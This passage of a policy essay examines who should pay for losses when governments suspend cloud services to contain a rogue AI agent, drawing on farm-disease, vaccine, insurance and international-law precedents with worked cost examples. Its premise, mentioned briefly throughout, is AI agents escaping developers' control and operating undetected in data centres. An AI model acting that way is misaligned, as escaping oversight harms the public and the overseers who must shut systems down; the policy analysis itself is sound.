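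The European Union moved almost as quickly after German officials wrongly blamed Spanish cucumbers for the *E. coli* outbreak of 2011. It first offered €150 million, which growers thought far too low. It raised the offer to €210 million within days and eventually paid about €227 million to growers of cucumbers, tomatoes, lettuces, peppers and courgettes. Spanish growers alone said they were losing almost that much each week. The EU aimed to pay growers up to half the usual price of vegetables they had to withdraw or destroy, and more if they belonged to producer organisations.

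These schemes helped people who might have waited years for a court. But the airlines were few, well organised and too important to ignore, while a Portuguese clinic that had never heard of the Irish data centre would have trouble finding the right office. Unpredictable aid also does little to improve the decision, because a cloud company can't count on it when deciding whether to obey. Companies that do expect a rescue may spend less on backup systems.

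### What payments to farmers teach about reporting

Livestock diseases create a problem similar to the one in Dublin, because governments need farmers to report a threat quickly even though officials may then destroy their animals. Compensation reduces what farmers lose by reporting, but if it is too generous, they have less reason to keep the disease out, which economists call moral hazard.

During the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, the British government paid farmers more than £1 billion for slaughtered animals. It offered standard rates to speed up the slaughter, and the National Audit Office found that valuers came to treat these rates as a minimum. Hotels and other tourism businesses lost billions of pounds, partly because officials had closed footpaths across the countryside, but they had no comparable right to payment. A scheme that paid only data centre owners would make the same mistake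 by leaving their customers uncompensated.

Bird flu payments make better use of the timing of a report. England compensates farmers for healthy birds that officials order killed, but not for birds that have already died of the disease, so a farmer who delays reporting receives less. Since October 2022, it has based the payment on the number of healthy birds when officials plan the cull, so farmers don't lose money while waiting for it to begin. The US requires large poultry farms to follow a disease-prevention plan to qualify for payments. It tightened its checks in late 2024, after some farms had received payments for several outbreaks.

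A similar calculation would apply to a cloud company that finds a suspicious agent in one of its buildings. Suppose reporting it would lead officials to isolate the building, costing the company $50 million. If the company hides the agent, it has a 20% chance of getting caught and paying a $100 million fine, or $20 million on average. Without compensation, hiding is $30 million cheaper. If the government pays 70% of the company's loss, reporting costs the company $15 million and becomes the cheaper choice. That remaining loss gives the company a reason to keep rogue agents out. If the government paid the full $50 million, the company would report just as readily but would have much less reason to prevent the next case.

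### Liability for warning, ordering, obeying and refusing

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) distinguishes three approaches to harm from AI agents. The "stick" is ordinary liability, which punishes carelessness and compensates victims. The "carrot" is immunity for companies that accept outside audits and disclose what they know. The "net" compensates victims regardless of who was at fault. A suspension probably needs some of each, because the people involved need different incentives.

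An engineer who fears a lawsuit over a false alarm may say nothing, while one who fears prosecution for false reassurance may warn about everything. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after a meeting that seemed to reassure residents of L'Aquila, days before an earthquake killed about 300 people. Appeal judges later acquitted the scientists. American states protect people from liability if they report suspected child abuse in good faith. An AI law could do the same for honest warnings while leaving people liable for lies and recklessness.

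Such immunity should cover the warning but not the carelessness that made it necessary. Otherwise, a developer that let an agent escape could avoid all liability by reporting the escape. But a developer that faced ruin if it reported might not report at all. A reasonable compromise is to reduce its liability, without removing it, if it reports promptly and hands over its records. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of an expert discussion, includes safe harbours of this general kind among its six tools.

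Most legal systems already protect officials who make a reasonable mistake. American law bars many claims against the federal government over policy judgements, and in England an official is personally liable for misusing a public office only if they acted in bad faith. This protection makes sense because an official who feared personal bankruptcy would wait for proof before ordering a shutdown. But it doesn't justify denying compensation to a hospital harmed by the shutdown, since the government can pay the hospital without holding the official liable.

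A cloud company that obeys an order to suspend service breaks its promises to customers, although its contracts usually excuse it. Customers can expect little compensation even for an ordinary failure. Amazon's standard terms for rented computing offer a credit of 10% of the monthly bill if availability falls below 99.99%, 30% if it falls below 99%, and 100% if it falls below 95%. A one-day outage reduces a month's availability to about 96.7%, so a hospital group that pays $100,000 a month would get a credit of $30,000, however much it had lost. If the government ordered the suspension, the group might get no credit, because Amazon excludes events beyond its reasonable control, which would probably include such an order.

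A penalty deters a company from refusing a shutdown order only if it exceeds what the company would lose by obeying. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum penalty is $20 million a day, and it would apply only after a hearing. A company that earns $50 million a day from a model would lose less by paying that penalty than by shutting the model down. The attorney general could ask a court to force the company to comply, but the AI agent might act before the hearing. The bill would require the government to consider a company's good-faith efforts when setting the penalty, which would help a company that tried to obey and failed.

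### Insurance and claims against the developer

The hospital might turn to its insurer next. Traditional policies for lost business usually require physical damage, and suspending a server doesn't damage it. Many cyber policies cover computer failures, but they often exclude losses caused by government orders or failures of public infrastructure. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its cyber insurers to exclude losses from major state-backed attacks. If nobody knows who controls the agent, the hospital and its insurer could spend years arguing over which clause applies.

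During the pandemic, whether insurance paid depended heavily on the policy's wording. American courts rejected most claims from businesses that had closed, on the grounds that the virus had not damaged their premises. In January 2021, Britain's Supreme Court ruled largely in favour of businesses whose policies covered disease or official restrictions. Insurers have since had time to tighten such wording. They also dislike covering losses that hit every customer on the same day, so governments probably can't rely on private insurance to pay for a mass suspension.

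A claim against the developer would face other obstacles. English courts generally don't award damages for purely financial losses. In *Spartan Steel* (1972), a contractor carelessly cut a power cable and stopped work at a factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace, and the profit on it, but not the profit on the metal it could have melted during the rest of the power cut. California's Supreme Court applied a similar rule in 2019 to businesses that had lost customers during a long gas leak. Most of what customers would lose in a suspension is purely financial, although a patient who was physically harmed would have a better claim.

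New European rules do little to fill the gap. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker is liable for defects. It covers death, injury, damaged property and some lost data, but not a company's lost income.

Contracts could divide some of the losses in advance. The Institute for Law & AI favours letting developers, users and intermediaries allocate liability among themselves, but notes that this can't work for outsiders who have no contract with them, such as the Portuguese hospital.

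British parliamentary committees have raised the wider problem of liability and redress. *Guardrails for growth*, from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "inadequate liability and redress mechanisms" among ten gaps and calls for action on each. It also proposes a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm and a set of digital rights with remedies. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, also identifies uncertain liability and the lack of an effective remedy as problems. An earlier report from the business committee called for software vendors to be liable for insecure products and warned of growing "private ownership of public risk", according to The Record's *Software companies must be held liable for British economic security, say MPs*.

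A duty to prevent harm would mainly help people injured by an AI system. It would help the hospital only if the law also treated a reasonable shutdown as part of the harm that the developer's carelessness caused. Gantner made a version of that argument in California and lost because of the regulator's special position, a reason that doesn't apply to AI developers.

### When the government took on the liability

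The American swine flu programme of 1976 shows how uncertainty over liability can delay an emergency measure, and how a government can resolve it. That summer, insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers. They feared the cost of defending thousands of lawsuits even if the vaccine was safe, since almost any illness after an injection might lead to a claim. The manufacturers would not supply the vaccine without cover, so in August Congress passed a law under which people who believed the vaccine had harmed them would sue the federal government instead. The government could then recover the money from a manufacturer that had been negligent.

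Vaccinations began in October. Some recipients developed the nerve disorder, and about 4,000 people filed claims. The government eventually paid roughly $90 million. Congress had set aside $135 million for the whole programme, so the payments added about two-thirds to its cost. In 1978 the government announced that people with the disorder would not have to prove negligence, but they still had to show that the vaccine had caused their condition.

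Taking on the liability got the vaccine to people within weeks, as Congress wanted. It also meant that the government, rather than the people who had followed its advice, paid for its false alarm. But the insurers' refusal was a warning of sorts, and Congress took on the liability without finding out how large the bill might be. A government should at least estimate the cost before promising to cover cloud companies during a suspension.

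A suspension would be simpler in one respect, because a cloud company's records would show exactly when a customer lost service, whereas doctors had to work out whether the vaccine had caused each illness. Customers and officials would argue mainly about how much the outage had cost. A fixed hourly payment based on the customer's type and size would avoid much of that argument, but it would overpay some customers and underpay others.

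### When one country suspends and another pays

If Ireland's order breaks a treaty with another country, Ireland might plead necessity. The usual statement of that defence is Article 25 of the rules on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The act must be the state's only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the countries the state owes the obligation to. A state can't use the defence if it helped to cause the emergency.

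Ireland could struggle on several points. Closing the eleven accounts might have been enough, so the suspension might not have been the only way. Portugal could argue that hospital care is an essential interest. The low probability of a real threat would be another difficulty. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that fear of a possible danger was not enough to excuse Hungary for abandoning a dam project it shared with Czechoslovakia. The Commission's commentary is more flexible, allowing some uncertainty about the future if the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril. It is unclear whether a 0.9% chance of an enormous disaster would qualify.

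Ireland may have to pay compensation even if its defence succeeds. Article 27 leaves open whether a state that acted out of necessity owes compensation for the losses it caused, and international judges have not settled the question. In 2006, the arbitrators in *LG&E v. Argentina*, a case over Argentina's economic crisis, decided that foreign investors had to bear their own losses while the emergency lasted. A country that wants a clearer answer needs an agreement on compensation beforehand.

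The problem is harder if another government asks Ireland to suspend. Suppose the United States passes on a warning with a 0.9% chance of being correct, and only a suspension in several countries, including Ireland, would prevent a $10 trillion loss. The suspension would cost $20 billion in all, of which Ireland would bear $2 billion. Ireland's share of the $10 trillion loss would be 0.5%, or $50 billion. A government that considered only Irish losses would therefore refuse, because its threshold for suspending would be a 4% chance that the warning is correct, twenty times the 0.2% threshold for the world as a whole.

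If the United States guaranteed 80% of Ireland's costs, Ireland would pay only $400 million and its threshold would fall to 0.8%, just low enough for it to agree. The United States would owe $1.6 billion. If it would suffer a quarter of the catastrophe's damage, the suspension would save it about $22 billion on average, far more than the guarantee plus several billion dollars of its own shutdown costs.

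The offer would also make the warning somewhat more believable. Ignoring its own shutdown costs, a government in that position would gain from paying $1.6 billion only if it thought the threat was at least 0.06% likely. This threshold rules out frivolous warnings but not weak ones, and it would not deter a hostile state willing to pay for an outage.

The guarantee should apply whether or not the threat turns out to be real. If it covered only false alarms, American officials would have a reason to insist afterwards that the threat had been real, and Irish officials would have a reason to deny it. Ireland might also ask for part of the money to be put in an account it could draw on immediately, since a new American president might not fully honor the promise.

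### Taxpayers, developers or a shared fund

Taxpayers are an obvious choice to cover the costs of a suspension, because the public benefits from the precaution. A government that pays also has to notice what its false alarms cost. However, if taxpayers pay for everything, AI developers have little financial reason to prevent the escapes and confusing incidents that lead to suspensions.

A levy on developers would put more of the cost on the companies that create the risk. But a flat levy would charge careful and careless companies the same amount, so companies with poor safety records should pay a higher rate. If the levy rose after every suspension, developers would have an incentive to dispute even sound warnings. Setting rates for several years at a time would weaken that incentive.

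A pooled fund spreads the cost over time and among companies. American nuclear operators have such an arrangement, in which each buys private insurance and all of them contribute if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also draws lessons for AI from nuclear energy, particularly on rules that stop companies from deliberately overlooking risks.

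California's Wildfire Fund reimburses utilities for claims above $1 billion, but a utility may have to repay the money if the regulator finds that the company acted imprudently. By the end of 2025, PG&E had received $851 million from the fund for the 2021 Dixie fire. After the Eaton fire near Los Angeles in January 2025 threatened to exhaust the fund, the state arranged up to $18 billion more.

The three sources can be combined. Suppose a one-day suspension over a false alarm costs $20 billion, and a law compensates different customers at different rates.

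| Who loses | Loss | Share compensated | Compensation | Loss they keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospitals and public services** | $3 billion | 100% | $3 billion | None |
| **Households and small firms** | $5 billion | 80% | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| **Large firms** | $10 billion | 30% | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| **Cloud companies** | $2 billion | 50% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| **Total** | **$20 billion** | | **$11 billion** | **$9 billion** |

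Large firms receive the lowest compensation rate because they can best afford spare systems and insurance. Hospitals receive full compensation, but only if they have kept and tested a way to work without the cloud. Cloud companies qualify only if they reported the AI agent promptly and obeyed the shutdown order.

A fund built from the levy pays the first $6 billion of the $11 billion, and taxpayers pay the other $5 billion. If investigators find that the firm that deployed the agent was careless, the fund recovers what it can from it, say $2 billion. Customers and cloud companies then bear $9 billion, taxpayers $5 billion, the fund $4 billion and the careless firm $2 billion.

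If such a false alarm happened once in ten years, the levy would have to raise about $600 million a year before any recoveries. If a more sensitive trigger caused ten in the same period, developers would have to pay $6 billion a year and taxpayers $5 billion. Legislators who chose the more sensitive trigger would have to defend those amounts in the budget, instead of leaving patients and shopkeepers to discover the cost later.

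The official should still use the full $20 billion when deciding whether to suspend, because compensation moves the loss from one group to another without reducing it. An official who counted only the taxpayers' $5 billion would use a threshold of 0.05%, a quarter of the correct one. Officials could easily make the same error with losses abroad. If the fund paid only Irish residents, the Portuguese hospital would receive nothing, and the loss from closing its appointment system would never appear in an Irish budget.
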